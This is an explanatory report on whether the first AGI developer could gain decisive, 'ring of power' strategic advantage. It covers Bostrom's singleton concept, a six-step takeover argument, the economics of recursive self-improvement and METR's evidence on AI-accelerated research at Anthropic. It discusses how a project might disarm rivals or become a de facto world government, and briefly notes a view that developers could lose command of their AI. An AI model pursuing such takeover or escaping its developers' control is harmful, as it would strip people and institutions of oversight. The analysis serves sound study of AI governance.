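# The "ring of power" view of AGI: could one developer gain unlimited strategic advantage?

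## The claim that whoever builds AGI first gains unlimited power

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Some people who build or study advanced AI think that whoever controls the first AGI could gain power that no rival could match, and they compare that power to the ring of power in J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the comparison on his personal blog on 10 April 2026.

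Tolkien's One Ring is a magic ring that the tyrant Sauron made to dominate others, and it corrupts nearly everyone who holds it. The heroes refuse to use it against him and set out to destroy it instead.

Altman wrote the post within hours of an attack on his San Francisco home. Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house early that Friday, and police arrested a man the same day (Dockery and Camino Gonzalez, 2026, *Molotov cocktail thrown at Sam Altman's home, man arrested*). According to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*, the post went up that afternoon with a family photograph and a reply to a critical magazine profile. Much of it concerns his own conduct. He called himself conflict-averse and said he was proud of having refused Elon Musk the "unilateral control" that Musk wanted over OpenAI, a dispute that recurs in the founders'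 emails.

PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* quotes Altman trying to explain why the AI companies fight so much. He says AGI has a "ring of power" dynamic that "makes people do crazy things". The ring, he says, is "the totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI'", not AGI itself.

That distinction matters for Altman's remedy, which is quite unlike Tolkien's. He wants to share AGI broadly rather than give it up, and "for no one to have the ring", as The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* quotes him. He proposes to do this by giving individuals more capability and keeping democratic systems in control. OpenAI would have a voice but not all the power. PC Gamer's writer wondered why an unelected executive should be a stakeholder at all if the goal is to democratise the tool.

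Altman held this position before the attack and has repeated it since. In June 2025, Altman (2025) wrote that superintelligence should be cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". Two weeks after the ring post, Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, again described power held by a few as a possible future, and SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reported the same worry from an August interview. On 30 November he added a call for limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people, which could rise as confidence in safety measures grows, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Such limits would reduce the power available to whoever controls the technology, whereas sharing it changes who holds that power.

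### Three claims in one comparison

People who use the ring as a comparison may mean any of three things:

- Power: AGI would give whoever controls it overwhelming power over everyone else.
- Corruption: the prospect of that power makes the people who seek it behave badly.
- Legitimacy: nobody should hold such power, even someone who means well.

Altman's post is mostly about corruption, though its remedy also reflects a concern with legitimacy. Owen Cotton-Barratt's essay *AI centralization and the one ring* also compares centralised AI projects to the ring.

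Each of the three claims can be true or false separately. A founder who wrongly believes that the winner takes everything may still cut corners to win, so the prospect of power can corrupt even if the power is not real. The case against holding such power also does not depend on corruption. *All Watched Over* (2026), a Windows on Theory blog post that followed a discussion about AGI with Altman, argues from American history that the United States lasted 250 years because of checks and balances, though not all its presidents were saints or geniuses. It adds that a well-behaved AI is no substitute for a democratic process, and that a centralised project that promises to hand power back later may never do so, much as bloody revolutions have often ended in authoritarian rule.

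Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, offers a reason to think AI makes the legitimacy problem worse than it was for kings and generals. In *These Parchment Barriers*, he points out that rulers have always needed many people to cooperate: soldiers and police to apply force, officials to run the state, and workers to pay taxes. Autonomous systems could do the policing and paperwork, and data centres could supply the revenue. A ruler with both would no longer have to bargain with the population. If Ball is right, one of the oldest limits on power disappears, whether the ruler is a company or an elected government.

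If the claim about power were false, all of this would be much less urgent. The claim is also the hardest of the three to assess, because it depends on technology that does not yet exist. Most of the terms people use to argue about it come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

### The terms

AGI has no agreed definition. Altman has called it "a weakly defined term" and uses it for systems that handle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses it for systems that can automate most tasks that people perform. Working at human level in many fields is a much lower bar than doing nearly all cognitive work, so a company could announce AGI in Altman's sense well before it had a system that could run an AI laboratory, let alone an economy.

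Superintelligence is a stronger notion than AGI. Bostrom (2017), in *Superintelligence*, first published in 2014, uses the word for a mind that thinks far better than people do in nearly every field that matters. Most versions of the ring argument depend on superintelligence at some point, and AGI matters in them mainly as the way to produce it.

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as "the level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable complete ..." (quoted in Takahashi, 2023, *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*). Takahashi tightens this definition by requiring that the leader have an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents. A leader could be far richer and better armed than everyone else and still fail this test if a single rival kept a weapon that the leader could not stop.

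*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can exert effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, and so could a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise left people alone.

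A decisive strategic advantage is easy to confuse with a singleton, which is a kind of world order. A developer with such an advantage could use it to form a singleton, for instance by stopping everyone else from catching up. Altman described to OpenAI's staff three ways of developing AI safely that the industry has discussed. In one, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs" (the chips that train and run AI models), in the words of the headline of The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. But a developer could also decline to use its advantage, and a singleton could arise by treaty without a dominant developer.

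Bostrom does not consider a singleton bad in itself, which puts him at odds with the claim about legitimacy. A good one could end arms races and prevent a single state or clique from using a technological lead against everyone else. But he worries that with a singleton "all the eggs are in one basket," so if it turned out bad, nothing outside it could make up for the failure. When a single state stagnates today, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it, and better ideas can come in from abroad. None of that would work if there were only one agency at the top.

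### Decisive power and unlimited power

Decisive power is roughly more power than all rivals have combined, and it need not be unlimited. If the rivals together have 100 units of power and the leader has 150, the leader's power is decisive but finite.

(The sum over all rivals is only a proxy. Rivals who fail to coordinate can lose to a leader who is weaker than all of them together, and a rival with one good deterrent can hold out against a leader who is much stronger.)

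Whether power is decisive also depends on the time and the opponents. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. The usual historical example is the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires. In an online reading group that Katja Grace led on Bostrom's chapter about decisive strategic advantage (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014), one participant noted that a few hundred men had twice overthrown an empire. Others replied that much of the Spaniards' success was due to imported disease, and that local rebels had joined them in large numbers. Even on the most generous reading, Cortés's advantage over the Aztecs did not extend to other European armies.

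Some limits would bind even a superintelligence with no rivals left. Takahashi goes through several:

- Energy. Erasing one bit of information costs at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the absolute temperature. At room temperature that comes to about 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Present computers use about 10⁻¹⁷ joules per switching operation, roughly 3,500 times the minimum, so there is a lot of room for improvement, and then there is a floor. (Reversible and some quantum computation could get under it, if anyone can build such machines at scale.)
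- Distance. A signal at the speed of light takes about 67 milliseconds to reach the far side of the Earth and as long again to return. The human brain responds in about 100 milliseconds. A system spread across the planet therefore cannot decide *as one mind* any faster than a person reacts, though local copies of it can.
- Prediction. Many forecasting problems get exponentially harder as they grow. If looking one step further ahead doubles the work, a thousand times more computing power buys about ten more steps.

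The stock of resources is also finite. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of another of Bostrom's chapters, gives his estimate that the matter and energy within reach of a space-colonising civilisation could support at least 10⁸⁵ computational operations. That number is enormous, but a singleton that owned all of those resources would still have to choose how to use them.

These limits are so far above present human capability that a developer could dominate every army and economy on Earth without coming near them, so they should not reassure anyone who fears a takeover. Takahashi himself finds no physical law against an ordinary device that matches the brain's computation. The limits do make "unlimited" the wrong word for the power a developer could gain, but the serious versions of the argument require only a lead over particular rivals, at a particular time, that lasts long enough to use.

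Bostrom thinks a singleton might remain stable forever, but only if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies were good enough to prevent any challenge from within. He also says that widespread cryptography could make a centrally controlled singleton harder to form.

### The argument in six steps

Amadori and colleagues call the view that the first developer of superintelligence wins everything the "dominance doctrine". They tell it in three stages. Automated research gives one actor an insurmountable lead in AI, the actor turns that lead into a decisive strategic advantage, and it uses the advantage to neutralise its opponents. Several assumptions are folded into those stages, and it helps to unfold them:

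1. AI accelerates AI research. AI systems take over most of the work of building better AI systems, which then do it better still. This loop is recursive self-improvement, and a period in which it drives progress much faster than human researchers could is an intelligence explosion.
2. A short lead becomes a wide capability gap. The lead is a matter of time, say six months. The gap is the difference in what two developers' systems can do on the same day. If progress is fast enough, six months is the difference between a system that matches good researchers and one that far exceeds them.
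3. Rivals do not catch up. They fail to discover the same methods, copy them, hire the people who know them or steal the trained model before the leader has made use of its gap.
4. Capability converts into economic and military power. Brilliant systems have to turn into money, factories, weapons or influence.
5. No government or rival intervenes in time. Those who stand to lose either do not see what is happening or cannot stop it by seizure, sabotage, embargo or war.
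6. The developer keeps command. The people in charge still control their own systems, and nobody takes the project away from them.

The most careful versions of the argument depend on these same steps. For example, *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short work-in-progress note from the research organisation Forethought, describes how the first AGI project could become a de facto world government. The project might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other military powers without bloodshed or block everyone else from building superintelligence. Forethought calls this speculative and says it holds only if the intelligence explosion is large enough, researchers can align the AI with its makers' wishes, and the project isn't "quickly checked by other actors". The note also lists "not much" as a possible outcome of AGI, if bottlenecks limit its effects and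 competitors soon catch up. Forethought rates a private company as the least likely kind of winner.

### What a chain of six steps is worth

Every step has to hold for the conclusion to follow, so the whole is less likely than any of its parts. Suppose each step has an 80% chance of happening, given that the ones before it have happened. Most people would call each of those a good bet. The chance that all six happen is

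0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26,

or about 26%. For the conclusion to be more likely than not, the steps have to average about 89% each. The 80% is an illustration and nobody's estimate.

There are two ways to misuse this arithmetic. One is to treat the steps as independent, when the probability of each should assume that the earlier ones have happened. If AI research speeds up enormously, a wide gap becomes more likely, and so does a government that reacts too late. Multiplying probabilities that were judged in isolation can easily give a total that is far too low. The other is to split the claim into too many steps. A critic can make any claim look improbable by cutting it into twenty steps and giving each a 90% chance, because the total is then only 12%.

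Believers also have the good reply that there may be several routes to the same end. Participants in the reading group on Bostrom's book suggested a few. One argued that a project does not have to outproduce the world if it can overpower a small, well-chosen part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. It might also steal resources instead of earning them. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who was sceptical overall, suggested that what counts as valuable could change suddenly, so that a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might hold 90% if everyone came to need AI research capacity.

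How much the extra routes help depends on where they join the chain. The routes just listed are mostly different ways to turn capability into power, so they strengthen only that step. Raising that step from 80% to certainty lifts the total from 26% to only 33%. A route that bypasses the chain can add more. Takahashi describes one in which an actor gains control of most of the world's computing resources without first setting off runaway self-improvement, though he thinks it would have to meet many stringent conditions. In another, luck gives someone a near-decisive lead and they lock it in before the rest recover. A route independent of the chain, with a 10% chance, would lift the total from 26% to about 34%.

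Bostrom's routes to a singleton include a gradual convergence of values, a self-enforcing moral code, and a world government formed after a catastrophe. These routes make a singleton more likely, but they don't support the claim that the first developer would run it.

### Who holds the view and who disputes it

Few people assert the whole chain without qualification. These come closest:

- Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, holds in *Situational Awareness* that a lead of mere months could be decisive, including in war.
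- Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect that a state with sole possession of superintelligence could gain a "strategic monopoly".
- Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks a temporary lead might become a durable advantage, and wants a coalition of democracies to have it.
- Forethought takes the world-government outcome seriously, on the conditions above.
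- Bostrom thought in 2005 that an eventual singleton was more likely than not. He is no advocate of a single owner: Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that AGI companies have shareholders all over the world.

The critics attack different links:

- Christiano sees little reason to treat AI as exceptional unless capabilities jump quickly and take most of the world by surprise.
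- Robin Hanson, an economist, expects power to stay divided among many centres, according to a commenter on Cotton-Barratt's essay.
- Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, challenges the rhetoric of an AI race, though he grants that a lasting advantage for the leader is plausible at some point.
- Adherents of what Amadori and colleagues call the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without letting any one actor prevail over all the others.
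- Adherents of the "extinction doctrine" largely accept the speed and the scale of the power, and deny that the developer would keep command of it.

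## Whether AI that does AI research speeds up without end

The first step in the ring argument is recursive self-improvement, the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. The mathematician I. J. Good was the first to state the idea, writing in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) dispute the "unquestionably" in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They think the explosion may not happen if ideas get harder to find or if something other than intelligence limits research.

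One turn of the loop has four steps:

1. AI systems write code, suggest changes to the way a model learns, and run experiments to see which changes help.
2. Some of the changes work, so the developer needs fewer calculations to reach the same level of capability.
3. The same chips can now train a better model, or run more copies of the present one.
4. The better or more numerous AI researchers start again at step 1.

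AI systems already help improve AI. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1%. AI systems have also become much better at reproducing published research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in 2024 they could reproduce the results of about 20% of the papers in one test, and fifteen months later they had nearly mastered the test.

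A 1% saving is too small to count as an explosion. An explosion depends on how much each round of AI research adds to the next. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the returns on cognitive reinvestment and treats it as the key issue.

### When the loop accelerates

Economists have a standard equation for research that builds on its own results. Charles Jones published a version of it in 1995, and much of the debate about an intelligence explosion uses some form of it:

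g = k·R^a / A^b

A is the level of AI software, which doubles when developers can reach the same capability with half the calculations. R is research effort, g is the rate at which A grows, and k is a constant that fixes the units. The two exponents decide what happens:

- a measures how much extra effort helps. With a = 0.6, twice the effort makes software improve about 1.5 times as fast. The gain is less than double because researchers duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results.
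- b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With b = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 29% unless effort rises.

As long as people do the research, R grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. AI researchers change that, because better software lets the same chips run more of them. If R grows in step with A, the equation becomes

g = k·A^(a−b)

and software improves faster and faster only if a is larger than b.

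If a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, each doubling of A takes about 7% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 6 months, the next takes 5.6 and the one after that 5.2. The infinite series of doublings adds up to 6 / (1 − 2^(−0.1)), so the runaway point comes after about 90 months. With a = 0.4 and the same b, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last, and there is no runaway point.

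| Software compared with the start | Months elapsed, a = 0.6 | Next doubling, a = 0.6 | Months elapsed, a = 0.4 | Next doubling, a = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0 | 6 months | 0 | 6 months |
| About 1,000 times better | 45 | 3 months | 84 | 12 months |
| About 1 million times better | 67 | 1.5 months | 251 | 24 months |
| About 1 billion times better | 78 | 3 weeks | 585 | 48 months |

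Even the slowing loop would improve AI software a thousandfold in seven years, without the developer hiring anyone or buying more chips. That is only a little below the recent pace, which is about threefold a year on the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use. The ring argument also doesn't strictly require endless acceleration. A burst that fades after two years could be enough if the leader has used its advantage by then.

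### Why the curve bends

Taken literally, the equation with a = 0.6 reaches infinity after 90 months, which no real process does. By the time a doubling takes one day, A has doubled about 75 times and software is about 4 × 10²² times as efficient as at the start. A model that once took 10²⁶ operations to train would then take a few thousand, which a person could do by hand.

Growth that speeds up as the growing quantity gets larger is called hyperbolic. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, point out that in finite systems frictions slow such growth long before it reaches infinity, so the curve bends into an S. They add that nobody knows where the bend lies for AI research, because its automation has only just begun.

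The equation has no bend because it treats a and b as constants and software as a single number. Cunningham and colleagues give several reasons why a loop might run strongly for a while and then stall:

- Low ceilings. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can improve that figure more than twofold.
- Parts that AI does not improve. Suppose two processes each take half of the computing cost and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost only halves, however good the AI becomes at that one process.
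- Scale. Many past improvements to algorithms paid off mainly in very large training runs. Without more chips for such runs, still better algorithms may add little.
- Narrow skill. AI may get much better at tasks whose results are cheap to check, such as making code run faster, and hardly better at anything else.

Of these, narrow skill poses the biggest problem for the ring argument. A developer's AI could rapidly get better at optimising AI software while the broader abilities that bring wealth and military power improved at an ordinary pace.

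The equation also leaves out factors that speed up the loop. It holds the number of chips fixed, but better AI earns money that can buy more chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for software efficiency, grows about tenfold a year. Each year, computation per dollar rises about 1.5-fold, spending on chips rises about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms contribute a factor of 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10.

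If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, it would grow ten-billion-fold in a decade. But AI researchers can raise only the software factor by thinking alone. The other two factors depend on factories and investors, so a loop confined to software starts at about threefold growth a year and has to accelerate from there.

### How fast ideas get harder to find

We can't observe a and b directly, but we can estimate their ratio. When software improves at a steady rate, growth in research effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so a/b equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. If AI supplies all the research effort, and effort (R) grows at the same rate as software (A), software progress accelerates when a/b is above 1.

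Cunningham and colleagues assume that software improves threefold a year and that research effort, counting staff and chips together, also grows threefold. The ratio of software growth to effort growth is therefore exactly 1, on the boundary.

The ratio is sensitive to its inputs. The collected estimates of software progress run from 1.5-fold a year, for the early training of small models, to tenfold, for the whole process of building a model. If effort grows threefold a year, the ratio runs from 0.4, at which the loop dies out, to 2.1, at which it keeps accelerating. How fast effort is growing is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If that means effort now grows faster than threefold a year, and software progress has not sped up to match, the ratio is lower.

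*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) sets out methods for estimating such returns, with case studies ranging from the productivity of whole economies to software. Whitfill and Wu interpret its results to mean that a *may* exceed b, though the evidence is imperfect and varies by field. There is more agreement that b is positive, meaning that ideas get harder to find. According to the Noahpinion post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach that conclusion for AI research, finding that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last.

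The exponent a may be low when research effort grows by running more copies of an AI. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Ramez Naam compares experiments on groups of AI agents with the assumptions in models that predict an explosion. He finds that more agents get through a set of separate problems faster, but that their gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop altogether. He admits that the data are thin. If he is right, the loop has to rely on making each copy smarter.

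All these ratios also count chips as part of research effort, but AI systems doing research supply only the labour. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) therefore gives cognitive labour a weight of 0.7, which is labour's share of research spending in general. Effort then grows as A^0.7 if everything else stays fixed, and the loop accelerates only if a/b is above about 1.4.

For AI the weight may be much lower. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. With a weight of one third, an explosion would require a/b to exceed 3, and none of the estimates above does. Those who think an explosion is possible can reply that AI labour might take over some of the work that now requires other inputs, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests. The debate over the compute bottleneck is about how far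 it could do so.

### Chips as a bottleneck

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. The *elasticity of substitution* between labour and chips measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, the two are substitutes, and clever researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by choosing their experiments better. If it is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers soon have no chips to run their experiments on.

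Suppose labour and chips contribute equal shares and the elasticity is 0.5. Research effort, relative to today, is then

2 / (1/labour + 1/chips).

When labour and the number of chips are both 1, research effort is 1. Raising labour to 10 raises effort to about 1.8. With unlimited labour, the term 1/labour falls to zero and effort reaches 2, so an infinite staff of AI researchers would only double research effort if the number of chips stayed the same. With a = 0.6, that doubling would make software improve about 1.5 times as fast, and progress would then slow again as ideas got harder to find.

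| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | no limit |

Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is above 1, an explosion in software alone requires only that a exceed b. If it is below 1, such an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which they think is implausible because human researchers alone could then set off an explosion.

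They also tried to measure how easily computing power can substitute for researchers, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers over those years. If the firms responded by using far more computing power per employee, the two inputs must be good substitutes. The data fit that explanation, with an estimated elasticity of substitution of 2.58.

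But frontier models also grew, and near-frontier experiments grew with them. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the estimate, counting how many near-frontier experiments a firm could run instead of how much raw computing power it had. The price of each experiment rose faster than wages. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra AI researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

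Two defensible ways of counting the same input therefore lead to opposite conclusions. The data can't settle the matter, because there are only 27 observations, one for each firm in each year, and they rely on a good deal of guesswork about wages and chips. Lacking better figures, Whitfill and Wu assume that every firm in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training its models. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, though the two figures may not count the same things. An error in the assumed ratio wouldn't affect the estimate based on frontier experiments if the true ratio stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu say the estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio drifted over the decade. Cunningham and colleagues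 call the earlier findings inconclusive.

Developers test many ideas on small models and extrapolate the results to large ones. If AI researchers became better than people at this, they could learn more from the same chips. That might get them around the bottleneck, because even a low elasticity would matter less. Whitfill and Wu assume in their calculations that AI researchers do not become better than people at this.

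### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues make this calculation for 2026, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score rises about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows 2.7-fold. If a/b is 1, those 6.5 points would have to raise research effort 2.7-fold for the loop to sustain itself, or roughly 15% per point.

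By their figures, the loop falls short of that. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

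Naam is more pessimistic. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a shortfall of less than a factor of two. Much of the difference could be due to how far one trusts staff's self-reports. In a survey by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If those gains replace the fourfold one, the same calculation gives 2% to 4% per point, so the loop would need to be roughly three to seven times stronger.

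Averages over 16 points also hide any change along the way, and Cunningham and colleagues think the latest points are probably worth more than the early ones. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, gives this some support. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index sorts Anthropic's AI research and development by how much of the work AI does, from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (AI alone). At AL4 the AI "leads", which means it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 (AI and people collaborate) or above, and none had reached AL5.

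The trend is steep, but the share of tasks AI does doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If AI finished 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The remaining tasks limit the overall speed, an effect engineers call Amdahl's law. According to The Decoder, this has already happened at Anthropic, where human review of code has become the new bottleneck.

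*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds a similar idea into a model of research. In that model, better AI technology can make each AI researcher cheaper to run, or it can shrink the set of tasks that only people can do. Because research tasks depend on one another, cheap AI labour is worth less while a stubborn set of human tasks remains. (The model deliberately omits shortages of chips for training and experiments.)

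Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges a further weakness in the index. There is no standard method for making such measurements, and a company that uses AI to evaluate AI-generated work may get a distorted result.

### METR's findings at Anthropic

METR published better evidence on 5 November 2026 in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. A small team spent 11 weeks studying data from inside the company. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team examined benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

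Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's version of the capabilities index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's own estimate six weeks earlier was at least 1.5 times, Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He notes that without the unreleased models, the data could still be read as a single jump in the spring and an otherwise unchanged trend.

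METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The index reflects training compute and software together. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year, as it has across the industry, and software used to improve threefold. For the combined rate of progress to double while training compute keeps to its old trend, software would have to progress more than three times as fast as before. Those are industry averages and may not fit Anthropic, but a speed-up of that size would be hard to reconcile with the ceiling of 1.5 in the example above. Either labour and chips are better substitutes than that example assumes, or Anthropic also gained from something else, such as more chips for experiments or better training data.

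The 1.9 estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it could reflect an acceleration limited to such tasks. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding and most of the other evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He said that publishing the details could give others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

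Even a solid doubling of research speed would not show that the loop sustains itself, because a one-off gain in productivity also raises research speed, which then levels off or falls. To tell the two apart, we need to know whether each new model still adds enough to the next. The only evidence is weak. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A doubling would clear Cunningham and colleagues' 15% threshold if both the internal model is less than about five points ahead of Mythos 5 and the employees' answers reflect real research output. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and coding is only part of research.

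METR's result supersedes one of Naam's arguments from September, that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. He now relies more on data from other companies. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with the length of real research tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the length of the tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete grew much more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts predicted. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company has not released equally detailed figures. The optimists' best evidence therefore comes from one laboratory and the sceptics' from two others, and the two sides use different measures.

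The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research will soon follow mathematics, where AI went from failing at sums to solving famous problems in about three years. He argues that both fields have many discoveries that mainly require great persistence (Noahpinion). But such discoveries run out, and Cunningham and colleagues list the possibility that AI's independent contributions quickly hit diminishing returns among the best arguments against a lasting acceleration.

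Forecasters have nonetheless moved their dates earlier since METR's report. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, for example, expects very rapid progress very soon and wants developers to pause. Mowshowitz himself thinks the chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 is somewhat below 50%, and warns that some people are overreacting to a few points on one company's chart.

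## Whether a short lead grows or closes

If AI research speeds up for the leading developer, it will speed up for the one in second place too, a few months later. The ring argument therefore also requires that a lead of a few months matter far more than it does now, and that the runner-up fail to catch up before the leader has used its advantage.

### How months turn into a capability gap

Let L be the lead and d the time in which capability doubles. If two developers follow the same curve, one behind the other, the capability gap between them is

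gap = 2^(L/d)

If capability doubles every four months, a developer with a four-month lead has a system twice as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every two weeks, the same lead spans almost nine doublings, and the leader's system is about 400 times as capable.

| Time to double | Gap with a 1-month lead | Gap with a 4-month lead | Gap with a 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
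| 4 months | 1.2 | 2 | 3.4 |
| 1 month | 2 | 16 | 128 |
| 2 weeks | 4.5 | about 400 | about 37,000 |

We are now roughly in the second row, while the case for a single winner needs something closer to the bottom rows. According to Cunningham and colleagues, 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to 2.7 times as much effective compute, so each doubling adds about 4.5 points. Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes the index, finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which means effective compute doubles about every four months.

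Whether a short lead grows or shrinks depends on two exponents: a, which measures the returns to research effort, and b, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the loop accelerates. If two developers are four months apart, the gap between them grows from a factor of about 1.5 at the start to 2.4 when doublings take three months and 21 when they take three weeks. With a = 0.4, the loop slows down, and the gap from the same four-month lead shrinks from about 1.6 to 1.3 over seven years.

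A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence applies this reasoning to today's leading AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years, and their products are fairly interchangeable. The author argues that in a rapid feedback loop, a lead of a few months could give the leader AI that neither public institutions nor any rival's AI could defend against, so people would have to rely on the leader's own AI for protection against it.

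"Capability" here is an index, such as software efficiency or effective compute, and a 400-fold gap in an index does not mean a 400-fold gap in power. Epoch AI calls a score on its own index "an abstract number" and uses an S-shaped curve to convert it into the result that a model with that score should get on each benchmark. On the steep part of the curve, a few points make a large difference to the result. Near the top, both developers' systems get almost everything right and the gap has no visible effect. Two programs that play perfect noughts and crosses draw every game, even if one is much more capable overall. The leader's advantage depends on whether its system can do some important task that the other developer's system can't.

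### Why a fast takeoff favours one winner

Bostrom's argument for a single winner depends mainly on how long the takeoff, his term for the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, lasts compared with the leader's head start. A project that is months ahead would finish a takeoff lasting weeks before the runner-up began, whereas many projects would go through a takeoff lasting decades at the same time. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the slow case as ordinary political and economic competition, in which few besides the largest governments and companies have much control over the outcome.

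Most forecasts now fall between those extremes, where the timing argument is weaker. Bostrom still thought the leader had a good chance in this middle range. According to a reader's summary of *Superintelligence*, he expected growth to accelerate after a crossover point, when the system does most of the work of improving itself. The leader would reach that point first and could pull away from a rival that had not, even if the takeoff as a whole was not fast.

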